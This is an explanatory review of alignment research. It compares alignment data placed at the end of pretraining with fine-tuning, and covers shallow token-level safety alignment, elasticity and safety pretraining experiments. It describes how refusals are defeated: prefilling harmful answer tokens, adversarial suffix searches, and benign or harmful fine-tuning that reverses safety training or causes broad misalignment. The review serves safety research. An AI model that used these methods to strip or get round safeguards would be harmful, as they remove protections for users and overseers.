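# Does Alignment Data Placed at the End of Pretraining Work Differently from Fine-Tuning?

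## What end-of-run training and fine-tuning each do to a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, which produces a base model, and then fine-tune it to act as an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend, has mostly been done in this later stage. Some researchers now also add alignment text while training the base model, either throughout or only near the end. Adding it only near the end takes less compute, because a developer can start from an existing model instead of training a new one for every attempt. It may give the model dispositions that outlast those from fine-tuning, or it may amount to fine-tuning a little earlier than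 usual.

### The training stages

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, consists of many small updates. For each update, the training software takes a batch of text, often several million tokens, and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. It then shifts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers, several billion in a mid-sized model) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. At a high rate, the model learns new material quickly but also overwrites old material quickly.

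Many developers use the AdamW optimiser, which keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients (the slopes of the loss) and uses them to scale the weight's updates. These averages are the optimiser state. Because of the scaling, the learning rate is a fair guide to how far a typical weight moves in one update.

The learning rate usually rises from zero during a short warm-up and then falls. It may fall along a cosine curve or follow the warmup-stable-decay pattern that *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes, in which the rate stays high and constant for a long stretch and then drops fast. By the end of a run the network is near a good solution. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), large steps then risk instability, while smaller ones suppress the noise in the gradients. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*,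 point out that the loss falls much faster during the drop than before it, and that developers exploit this by saving valuable data for the end. This last stretch, with its falling rate and usually better data, is called annealing.

Midtraining overlaps with annealing. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) defines midtraining as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that adds more specialised data while keeping some general text. Continued pretraining is further next-token training of a finished base model on a chosen body of text. The paper treats it as the limiting case of midtraining, with no general text, although other groups do include some.

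Everything after the base model is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with next-token prediction, but on example conversations. Preference optimisation, most often in the form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse. It raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the model as the reference point. Each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ gets a score

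$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen copy and $|y|$ the length of the reply. The score is positive when the model now gives the reply a higher probability than the copy does. For a better reply $y_1$ and a worse reply $y_2$, the version in a recent open recipe maximises

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_1) - s(y_2)]\big)$$

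where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that discourages the model from drifting far from the copy. In reinforcement learning, finally, the model writes its own replies, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published that recipe in *Olmo 3*, along with the data and settings of every stage. Their 7-billion-parameter assistant without a separate thinking phase went through the following stages in order.

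| Stage | Amount of training | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 |
| SFT | 3.4 billion tokens | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO | 260,000 preference pairs | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, with linear decay |
| Reinforcement learning | 450 steps | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, constant |

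Midtraining here restarts the learning rate at about seven times its value at the end of pretraining. SFT uses a little under 40% of the midtraining rate, and DPO and reinforcement learning use rates about 200 times lower than the midtraining rate. The stages also overlap in content, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the midtraining mix.

### Three accounts of late placement

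A developer with a body of alignment text can use it near the end of base-model training or during SFT. On the most hopeful account, the earlier placement changes the model more fundamentally. The base model would learn descriptions of AI behaviour in the same way as it learns facts about chemistry, and these descriptions would shape what Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call the alignment prior in *Alignment Pretraining*. This prior is the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours from which a base model draws when prompted to act as a particular persona. Post-training would then start with a model already more disposed to aligned behaviour. If this is right, the behaviour should survive later training better than if the developer had used the same text in SFT.

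A sceptic can reply that late placement is a form of fine-tuning, since training on a few hundred million tokens at the end of a run makes a small number of final updates on narrow material, as fine-tuning does. If so, the result should be as shallow as fine-tuned alignment, which often affects only the first few tokens of a reply. Any advantage should also disappear if both methods use the same format, loss, learning rate and mixture.

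The end of pretraining may also be too late, if only early or interleaved exposure changes the base model's representations. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that late interventions may be superficial, so that later fine-tuning easily removes them. They also raise the opposing concern that very early interventions may hold back a model that has not yet learned basic linguistic structure. If the end is too late, late placement could look as good as early placement at first but fall behind after further training.

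### Five differences that change together

An experiment that compares midtraining with SFT compares more than timing. When a developer moves alignment data from SFT to the end of pretraining, five things usually change: the data's position in the run, the format of the text, which tokens the loss is computed on, the learning rate and optimiser state, and whether ordinary text is mixed in.

A text's position in training determines what the model has already learned when it trains on that text and how much training follows. Text in the middle of pretraining is followed by hundreds of billions or trillions more tokens, whereas SFT data is followed only by preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, at very low learning rates, until somebody fine-tunes the released model.

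End-of-run alignment data usually consists of documents, while fine-tuning data usually consists of dialogues. Tice and colleagues generated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction passages in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice, takes the aligned action and has reasons for avoiding the alternative. An SFT example shows the assistant answering a user. The two formats could teach different things, since a document describes an assistant from outside and a dialogue demonstrates one. Neither format is restricted to one stage, however, as the Olmo 3 midtraining mix includes instruction data.

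The loss can cover all the text or only part of it. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ both stages minimise

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

In midtraining, the mask $m_t$ is 1 for every token. In SFT, it is usually 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the rest, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), though Tice and colleagues ran their SFT without masking. A model trained with loss only on the assistant's tokens learns how to reply to a situation. With loss on every token, it also learns to predict the situation itself and any commentary on it.

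Kotha and Liang distinguish midtraining from fine-tuning by whether the optimiser is reset. Their fine-tuning runs clear the optimiser state and start a new learning rate schedule, while their midtraining runs continue under a single schedule. Not all published recipes follow this division, and the Olmo 3 team restarts the learning rate for midtraining too. The two stages can also share a peak learning rate. *SPT* (2026) uses 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both, with loss on all tokens in midtraining and on the assistant's tokens in SFT. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models responded better to SFT when their learning rate had never decayed before SFT.

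Midtraining mixes alignment data with ordinary text, which is mostly absent from SFT. Adding ordinary text to a later stage is known as replay. Developers usually do it to prevent forgetting, but it can also keep the model from bringing up the new material where it isn't relevant. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic documents to teach models false facts. The models brought up those facts in answer to unrelated questions unless the researchers mixed in web text and marked the synthetic documents with a tag.

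### What a fair test holds fixed

If each of the five differences had only two settings, there would be 32 possible training runs. Comparing ordinary midtraining with ordinary SFT covers two of them, which differ in all five settings. If midtraining does better, any of the five differences could be the cause, or several in combination. A fair test therefore varies one and holds the other four fixed, with the same content and number of tokens in both runs.

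Existing experiments cover some combinations of format, loss, mixture and position. In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web documents with a pretraining-style loss, but they started from a model that had already been through post-training. The format, loss and mixture were therefore those of midtraining, but the position was that of fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues compared midtraining with a short continued pretraining, using the same 500-million-token synthetic mix, the same peak learning rate and the same final rate of zero. Position still changed together with mixture, because synthetic text made up about 1% of the midtraining tokens and half of the continued pretraining tokens. In their whole-run condition, the quantity also changed, to about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens.

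Position and learning rate are especially hard to separate because, in a decaying schedule, later documents are trained on at a lower rate. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured their combined effect. They re-ran the official 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced a small part of its data with one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The institute's original run served as the control. For documents that the model saw once, in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates, log-likelihood rose by 0.0843 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token, and 21% of that gain remained at the end of the stage. For documents seen after update 20,000, the gain was 0.0217, of which 82% remained.

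Multiplying the two figures gives about 0.018 in both cases. A researcher who looked only at the finished model would conclude that position made no difference, when stronger initial learning and heavier forgetting had nearly cancelled out. Banaei and colleagues warn that the cancellation depends on this schedule. Their experiment also measures memory for individual documents, and a disposition supported by thousands of documents may fade differently. Varying position while holding the learning rate fixed would require either a stretch of training at a constant rate or a restart to the same rate at each position, and common recipes do neither. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, whose reasoning stage changes the data mix and speeds up the learning rate decay at the same time, without establishing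 that this combination is best.

### A worked example

The following calculation is illustrative. A developer has 500 million tokens of alignment text and a base-model run of 550 billion tokens, of which the last 50 billion are midtraining. The developer can spread the text over the whole run, put it in midtraining only, or train on it alone afterwards. The settings come from Tice and colleagues, whose runs had these proportions:

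- Pretraining follows a cosine from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.
- Midtraining and continued pretraining each follow a cosine from 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ to zero.
- SFT follows a cosine from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to zero.
- A batch holds about 4.2 million tokens, or 1.05 million in SFT.

The average rate of a cosine schedule lies halfway between its highest and lowest values, which gives the fourth column below.

| Placement of the 500 million tokens | Share of the data | Alignment tokens per update | Average learning rate | Number of updates | Tokens after an average alignment token, same run |
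|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the whole run | 0.09% | 3,800 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 131,000 | 275 billion |
| In midtraining | 1% | 42,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 11,900 | 25 billion |
| Alone, as continued pretraining | 100% | 4.2 million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 119 | 0.25 billion |
| Alone, as SFT | 100% | 1.05 million | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 477 | 0.25 billion |

Across placements, the alignment text's share of the data varies by a factor of 1,100, while the average learning rate varies by a factor of less than four. Multiplying share, learning rate and number of updates gives an estimate of the alignment text's total influence on the weights. The totals are close, at 0.018 for the whole run, 0.013 each for midtraining and continued pretraining, and 0.019 for SFT. They are only rough, because AdamW scales its steps by gradients that depend on the whole mixture. The placements differ far more in how concentrated this influence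 is and in how much other training follows.

An average learning rate also doesn't show how much the rate changes during midtraining. If the developer put all 500 million tokens into the last tenth of midtraining, they would make up 10% of the data there, but the average learning rate would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶, less than a hundredth of the midtraining peak. Two experimenters could both report adding alignment data "late in midtraining" even though their update sizes differed by a factor of 100.

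### Four measures of depth

Comparing how deeply two methods work requires a measurable definition of depth. In their study of implanted facts, Slocum and colleagues divided the depth of a belief into generality, robustness to challenge, and similarity to genuine knowledge inside the network. The same three properties apply to dispositions, and a fourth property matters for alignment, which is whether they survive later training.

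Retention is the share of an effect that remains after later training. To measure it, an experimenter takes the difference between a treated model and an untreated one, gives both the same further training, and divides the new difference by the old one. Banaei and colleagues used the full official post-training of OLMo 2 1B as the further training and found that 89% of the average effect on document likelihood remained. Retention of alignment is usually tested with benign fine-tuning, such as training on school mathematics.

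Generalisation is how training carries over to situations unlike those in the training text. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents for 2,671 of their test questions and none for another 1,503, which they drew from different source material. Slocum and colleagues tested situations further from the training text. After teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

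Resistance to adversarial prompting is how often the behaviour holds when someone tries to break it. Sam and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for strings of text that make the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue against the implanted fact over four turns of conversation.

Changes in a network's internal representations can be measured with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations. Sam and colleagues trained linear probes on final-layer activations to tell safe text from harmful text. The more easily a probe separates the two, the more clearly the network encodes the distinction, though the distinction may not affect its output.

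A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a persuasive system prompt made a model apply a false fact across many indirectly related tasks, so generality was high, but the model abandoned the belief when challenged, and probes showed that it still represented the claim as false. A model trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Sam and colleagues found that introducing safety data earlier made safe and harmful text easier to separate inside the network, but under ordinary sampling, models often resisted harmful requests best when the data started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining.

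Whether a given model stays aligned can depend on what it is later trained on. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and misalignment rates generally stayed where post-training had left them. They also fine-tuned models on subtly harmful medical, financial and sports advice, which is known to make models misbehave far outside those subjects. All four models they tested this way became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on extra alignment documents throughout pretraining.

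## What it means for fine-tuned alignment to be shallow

Much of the interest in late placement comes from the complaint that fine-tuning changes too little of the model. A fine-tuned assistant may refuse harmful requests reliably even though its predictions differ from the base model's only at the start of a reply. If so, anything that disturbs the start of the reply could remove the refusal.

### Measuring depth token by token

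The best-known evidence comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared two open base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the chat versions that their developers had fine-tuned for safety. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ that precede position $t$ in a reply, it is

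$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when both models give the same probabilities.

Suppose that only two tokens can open a reply, one beginning a refusal and the other an answer. The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.20 and 0.80. The divergence is 0.95 log(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.80), or about 1.34 nats. Fifty tokens later, the aligned model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28, and the base model gives them 0.70 and 0.30. The divergence is then about 0.001 nats.

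Qi and colleagues paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer and computed the divergence between the aligned and base models at every token of the answer. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer has started, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

Such a small change can be enough because the base model already tends to continue a refusal once one has begun. Without any safety training, Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers made each reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, with no change to the weights. Fine-tuning therefore only has to make such an opening likely. The Llama-2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

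Ordinary alignment data also gives the model little reason to learn more than this. People who write SFT examples do not start with harmful advice and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once hardly ever produces the later harmful tokens that a low score would discourage. The probability of a harmful reply $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

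If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor is still one. The second factor did stay high in the Llama-2 chat model, which produced harmful output in 42.1% of tests when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

### Benign fine-tuning and deeper training

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on three harmless tasks. Its harmfulness rate, initially 1.5%, rose to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, 15.4% after database queries and 3.3% after school mathematics. In a separate analysis of the first two tasks, nearly all of the increase came in the first ten updates, by which point the rates had reached 22.1% and 13.6%. After more than 600 updates, they were 25.5% and 14.9%.

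The proposed explanation again involves the first tokens. A chat model is likely to open with a pleasantry such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new training examples go straight to the answer, so their first tokens have a high loss and produce large gradients. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that the resulting large updates also disturb the refusal openings, which occupy the same positions.

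One of their control runs suggests that raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates is a simpler remedy than deeper alignment. With this warm-up, ordinary fine-tuning on the same three tasks left harmfulness at 3.8%, 3.3% and 2.9%, and the model learned the tasks just as well, though its alignment was no deeper than before. A retention test without warm-up may therefore mostly measure the damage from the first few updates. Warm-up gave no protection against training on 100 harmful examples, which raised harmfulness to about 89% with or without it.

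To test whether deeper alignment would be more robust, the researchers trained the Llama-2 chat model further on 256 harmful instructions. Half of the time, the target response was an ordinary refusal. The rest of the time, it began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before refusing, so that the model learned to refuse even after starting to comply. The training data also included ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general behaviour. After this training, the model diverged more from the base model at later tokens and was more robust on every measure in the following table. The fine-tuning runs in the table had no warm-up.

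| Harmful output from the Llama-2 chat model | Original | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens of a harmful answer in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| After fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| After fine-tuning on school mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

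The original model had not received the extra safety training, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of safety training rather than its depth. Still, the whole change came from fine-tuning with the loss computed on the assistant's replies, so fine-tuning can evidently affect tokens deeper in a reply when the data requires it.

### Later work on token depth

Researchers still treat shallow alignment as an established finding, as *ShallowDefend* (discussed below) did in October 2026. Newer work has mostly tried to explain it or to change which part of the reply the alignment affects.

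Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute this shallowness to how predictable a refusal becomes once it has begun. A model learns little from a token that it already expects. They show that if the base model gives the next token a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predicted probabilities is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw scores. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about $0.14\,C$. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening of a reply, both for refusals and for harmful answers. However, Lyu and colleagues describe values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language, and at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, which is too loose to guarantee a small gradient. The theorem therefore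 describes an idealised case, and the tendency is weaker in real models.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the concentration to next-token training in general. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights that handle them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. If that is the main cause, training on documents has the same problem. The explanation from predictability is more favourable to documents, because it implies that a model learns most where its predictions are wrong. In a story about an AI system that decides against deceiving its operators, the model could learn most from a passage halfway through.

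Two later studies changed where the effect occurs by changing the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the preference data in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard DPO. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before giving a decision. The divergence produced by safety training spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. The effect seems to be concentrated wherever the reply format places the decision, which in an ordinary refusal is the first few words.

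Alignment may be shallower in a model's output than in its internal representations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn at various points in a reply and trained linear probes on the model's activations there. The probes separated harmful from harmless text better at later points in the reply, whereas the reply's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. An aligned model can therefore represent a reply as harmful while continuing to write it. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) uses a similar idea. It has the model reassess the request and its partial reply during generation, which made the model more resistant to attacks with less than 20% overhead.

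### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation for fragile alignment in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour because the pretraining data is so much larger than the alignment data. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. An efficient code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on a token of probability $p$, so a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a token with probability 1/8 costs three. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text. Ji and colleagues assume that a model of limited size compresses all its data sets jointly, and that the probability of a continuation in the pooled data is an average weighted by size:

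$$p = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p_i}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the continuation in data set $D_i$ and $|D_i|$ is the size of that set. The largest set dominates the average.

Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small amount of new data, such as a later fine-tuning set. Write $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be normalised measures of how well the model compresses the first two sets. When $k$ is large and $l$ is small, the theorem states that

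$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means equal up to a constant factor. New data thus disturbs the model's fit to the alignment data about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

They tested the idea in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three data sets and saved a copy of the model after each third of the training. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. But the two directions use different answers as targets, so the loss may be lower only because the earlier copies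 write more predictable text.

In the second test, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models that had seen more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the model coming close to its pretraining distribution. The initial fall was also faster in larger models (Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). Training on negative reviews first gave a similar pattern. A return to a common starting point would explain why the models converge, but not why those with the most positive training ended below the others.

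### What elasticity predicts for late data

For a developer with 500 million tokens of alignment text and a base-model run of 550 billion, $k$ is about 1,100, whether the text is used early in pretraining, in midtraining or in SFT. With ten times as much alignment text, $k$ would be about 110. On this reading, elasticity implies that the effect depends on the amount of text regardless of training stage, so moving a fixed body of text from SFT to the end of pretraining would gain nothing. Tice and colleagues instead cite elasticity as a reason to think that tendencies acquired early may be hard to overwrite.

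The theorem supports neither conclusion. It treats the model as if it had trained on the union of the data sets, so the order of training doesn't affect the calculation. The argument assumes that the training stage at which data appears makes no difference, so the theorem can't be evidence for that claim.

The assumption also fits real fine-tuning poorly. In Olmo 3, the SFT data amounts to less than 0.06% of the pretraining data. If the pretraining data made a refusal 10% likely in some situation and the SFT data made it certain, the pooled probability would be about 10.05%, yet fine-tuned chat models refuse most harmful requests. SFT has a far larger effect than its share of the data because it comes last and because the model learns to behave differently in a chat than in other text. Learning to behave differently by context could also help alignment documents, since they compete mainly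 with other text about AI systems rather than with the whole corpus.

The theorem also does not establish that more alignment data makes alignment last longer. It gives only the ratio between how fast the fit to the alignment data changes and how fast the fit to the pretraining data changes. According to the formulas at the end of the proof, when $k$ is large, each new token changes the fit to the alignment data at a rate proportional to $1/|D_1|$, regardless of the size of $D_2$. The ratio is large because the fit to the pretraining data barely changes. Ten times as much alignment text would make the ratio ten times smaller without slowing the loss of alignment.

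Experiments that vary placement don't support a simple rule based on quantity either. In the experiments by Sam and colleagues, models that received safety text earlier also received more of it, but they were not consistently safer. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, 500 million alignment tokens at the very end of base-model training led to 15.2% misalignment after post-training, compared with 13.2% for about ten times as many tokens spread over the whole run. Both studies changed quantity and position together, so their results can't show how much each contributes. The OLMo 2 experiment held quantity fixed and found near-equal results for early and late documents, as a theory in which order doesn't matter would predict, but this finding depended on the learning rate schedule.

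Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment. Their experiments show that a small amount of opposing data can quickly undo fine-tuning. They do not show whether the effects of the fine-tuning text would have lasted longer if it had been placed at the end of pretraining.

### A thin change over intact capabilities

Shallowness can also refer to what fine-tuning does inside the network. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small transformers whose abilities they could specify exactly. They built some directly from a program and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

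In one task, Jain and colleagues took a model that could already count how often one letter occurred in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same number, so the model could get the right answer by keeping its old ability and adding a constant. They call such an addition a wrapper. When they removed a few weights or neurons, the old behaviour often came back. Linear probes could still read the old answer from the network's activations, and a few updates on pretraining data restored the original ability. Models trained on simple children's stories gave similar results.

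Studies of full-sized models support the same conclusion, though less directly. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025) found that current alignment methods capture useful assistant-like behaviour that base models already have but do not extend it. With well-chosen examples in the prompt, a base model could imitate an aligned model surprisingly well without any fine-tuning. The experiment in which a few fixed opening words made base models refuse is also consistent with this finding.

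It is less clear whether the result distinguishes fine-tuning from late placement. Jain and colleagues found wrappers when the model already had an ability relevant to the new task. A base model near the end of pretraining can already describe a careful assistant, so late documents might also only make that description more likely. A difference could more plausibly come from the learning rate. The study covers fine-tuning at rates one to three orders of magnitude below the average pretraining rate. DPO in Olmo 3 falls within that range, at a rate 300 times lower than the pretraining peak. SFT peaks at a little over a quarter of the pretraining peak and midtraining at more than two-thirds, so the result may not apply to either.

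### Three senses of "shallow"

The studies above use "shallow" for three properties: an effect limited to the first few tokens of a reply, a small or localised change in the weights, and alignment that a little further training can reverse. These properties don't always occur together. Warm-up made the Llama-2 chat model's alignment much harder to reverse by benign fine-tuning, but didn't extend its effect any further into the reply. Conversely, the model trained to extend alignment further into the reply still gave harmful replies to more than half of the instructions after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

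The first sense of "shallow" applies least well to documents. A synthetic news article or story has no reply opening, and midtraining computes the loss on every token, so a model can't fit the text by learning a few stock phrases. This advantage comes from the format rather than the training stage. Sam and colleagues included conversations with requests and refusals in their pretraining data, and a model could learn those through their opening words at any point in the run. SFT also normally follows document training, and it may add shallow refusals to what the model learned from the documents. Document training may also allow a different shortcut, in which a model learns to predict stories about well-behaved AI systems but doesn't apply them when it answers a user.

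Alignment from late documents could easily be shallow in the second sense, since a short continued pretraining run may involve even fewer updates than SFT, as in the worked example above. Sam and colleagues found that models given safety data earlier separated harmful from safe text more clearly in their internal representations, but the difference was slight unless the data also contained tags marking harmful text.

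The third sense applies to any training, whatever its format or position. Tice and colleagues saw stability after benign fine-tuning, but crediting late placement for it would require an SFT comparison with the same content and the same later training, including its warm-up.

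## Safety data from the start or later: small models trained from scratch

Researchers have to pretrain a new model for each point at which they want to start adding safety data. This is expensive, so the experiments use models of 124 million to four billion parameters and compare only a few starting points. The data is mostly labels, rewritten web pages and refusals, unlike the documents about AI behaviour described earlier, and the experiments usually test whether the model produces harmful text.

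### Labelling good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, looked for ways to let a model learn from undesirable text without imitating it. The method that worked best overall, conditional training, adds a label to every sentence of the corpus. A scoring program, such as a classifier for toxic language, rates each sentence, and the training software puts one of two special tokens in front of it, depending on whether the score passes a threshold. If $x^i$ is a sentence and $c^i$ its label, the model learns to maximise

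$$\log \pi(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots)$$

which is ordinary next-token prediction on the labelled text. To use the finished model, the developer starts with the token for acceptable text, and the model continues with the kind of sentence that followed this token in training.

The models used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Separate runs trained models to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal information such as telephone numbers, or to write Python code that follows the standard style guide. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the models' text was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training from the first token. The conditionally trained model did about as well as the ordinary one on general language tasks.

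To test a late start, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of the run and switched them to conditional training for the remaining 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens. The underlying text and its order stayed the same. Models trained with labels from the start produced 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for those with labels only in the second half and 0.0023 for those with labels only in the last tenth. The late-trained models were also more vulnerable to prompts that a second language model wrote to draw out personal information and improved over ten rounds. The model with labels from the start took all ten rounds to reach the score that a late-trained model had after one.

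These results favour an early start, but the late models trained on much less labelled text, half as much in one case and a tenth as much in the other. Korbak and colleagues link alignment closely to how much feedback a model receives. They also restarted the learning rate schedule for the late runs and tuned the rate and batch size separately. They fine-tuned some models on language tasks to check their abilities, but did not measure whether the advantage in toxicity or privacy survived this fine-tuning.

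### Rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a much larger set of interventions and did test them after further training. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote text scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining the risks and context. In one example, the caption of a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The researchers used text scored 4 or 5 to create dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses, gives a reason and, where possible, offers an alternative. They then turned these dialogues into articles like those on educational websites, which they call moral education data.

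Finally, they marked harmful text by having the training software insert a special warning tag at a random 5% of positions in the sequence. Safe text never contained the tag. The probability that a model trained this way gives to the tag as the next token is therefore an estimate of how harmful a passage is. SafeBeam, a decoding method (a procedure for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities), uses this estimate. It keeps several candidate replies during generation, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

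Maini and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and released the result as SafeLM. Before any instruction tuning, the ordinary base model gave harmful completions to 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model. After instruction tuning that included refusals, all models had attack success rates (the share of harmful requests that lead to harmful output) near zero. The differences returned once the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

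| Pretraining data | Attack success after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added | about 8% |

Removing all harmful text made the model slightly less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Including explanations and refusals in pretraining helped even though every model also received safety data during instruction tuning, so pretraining contributed something that this instruction tuning had not.

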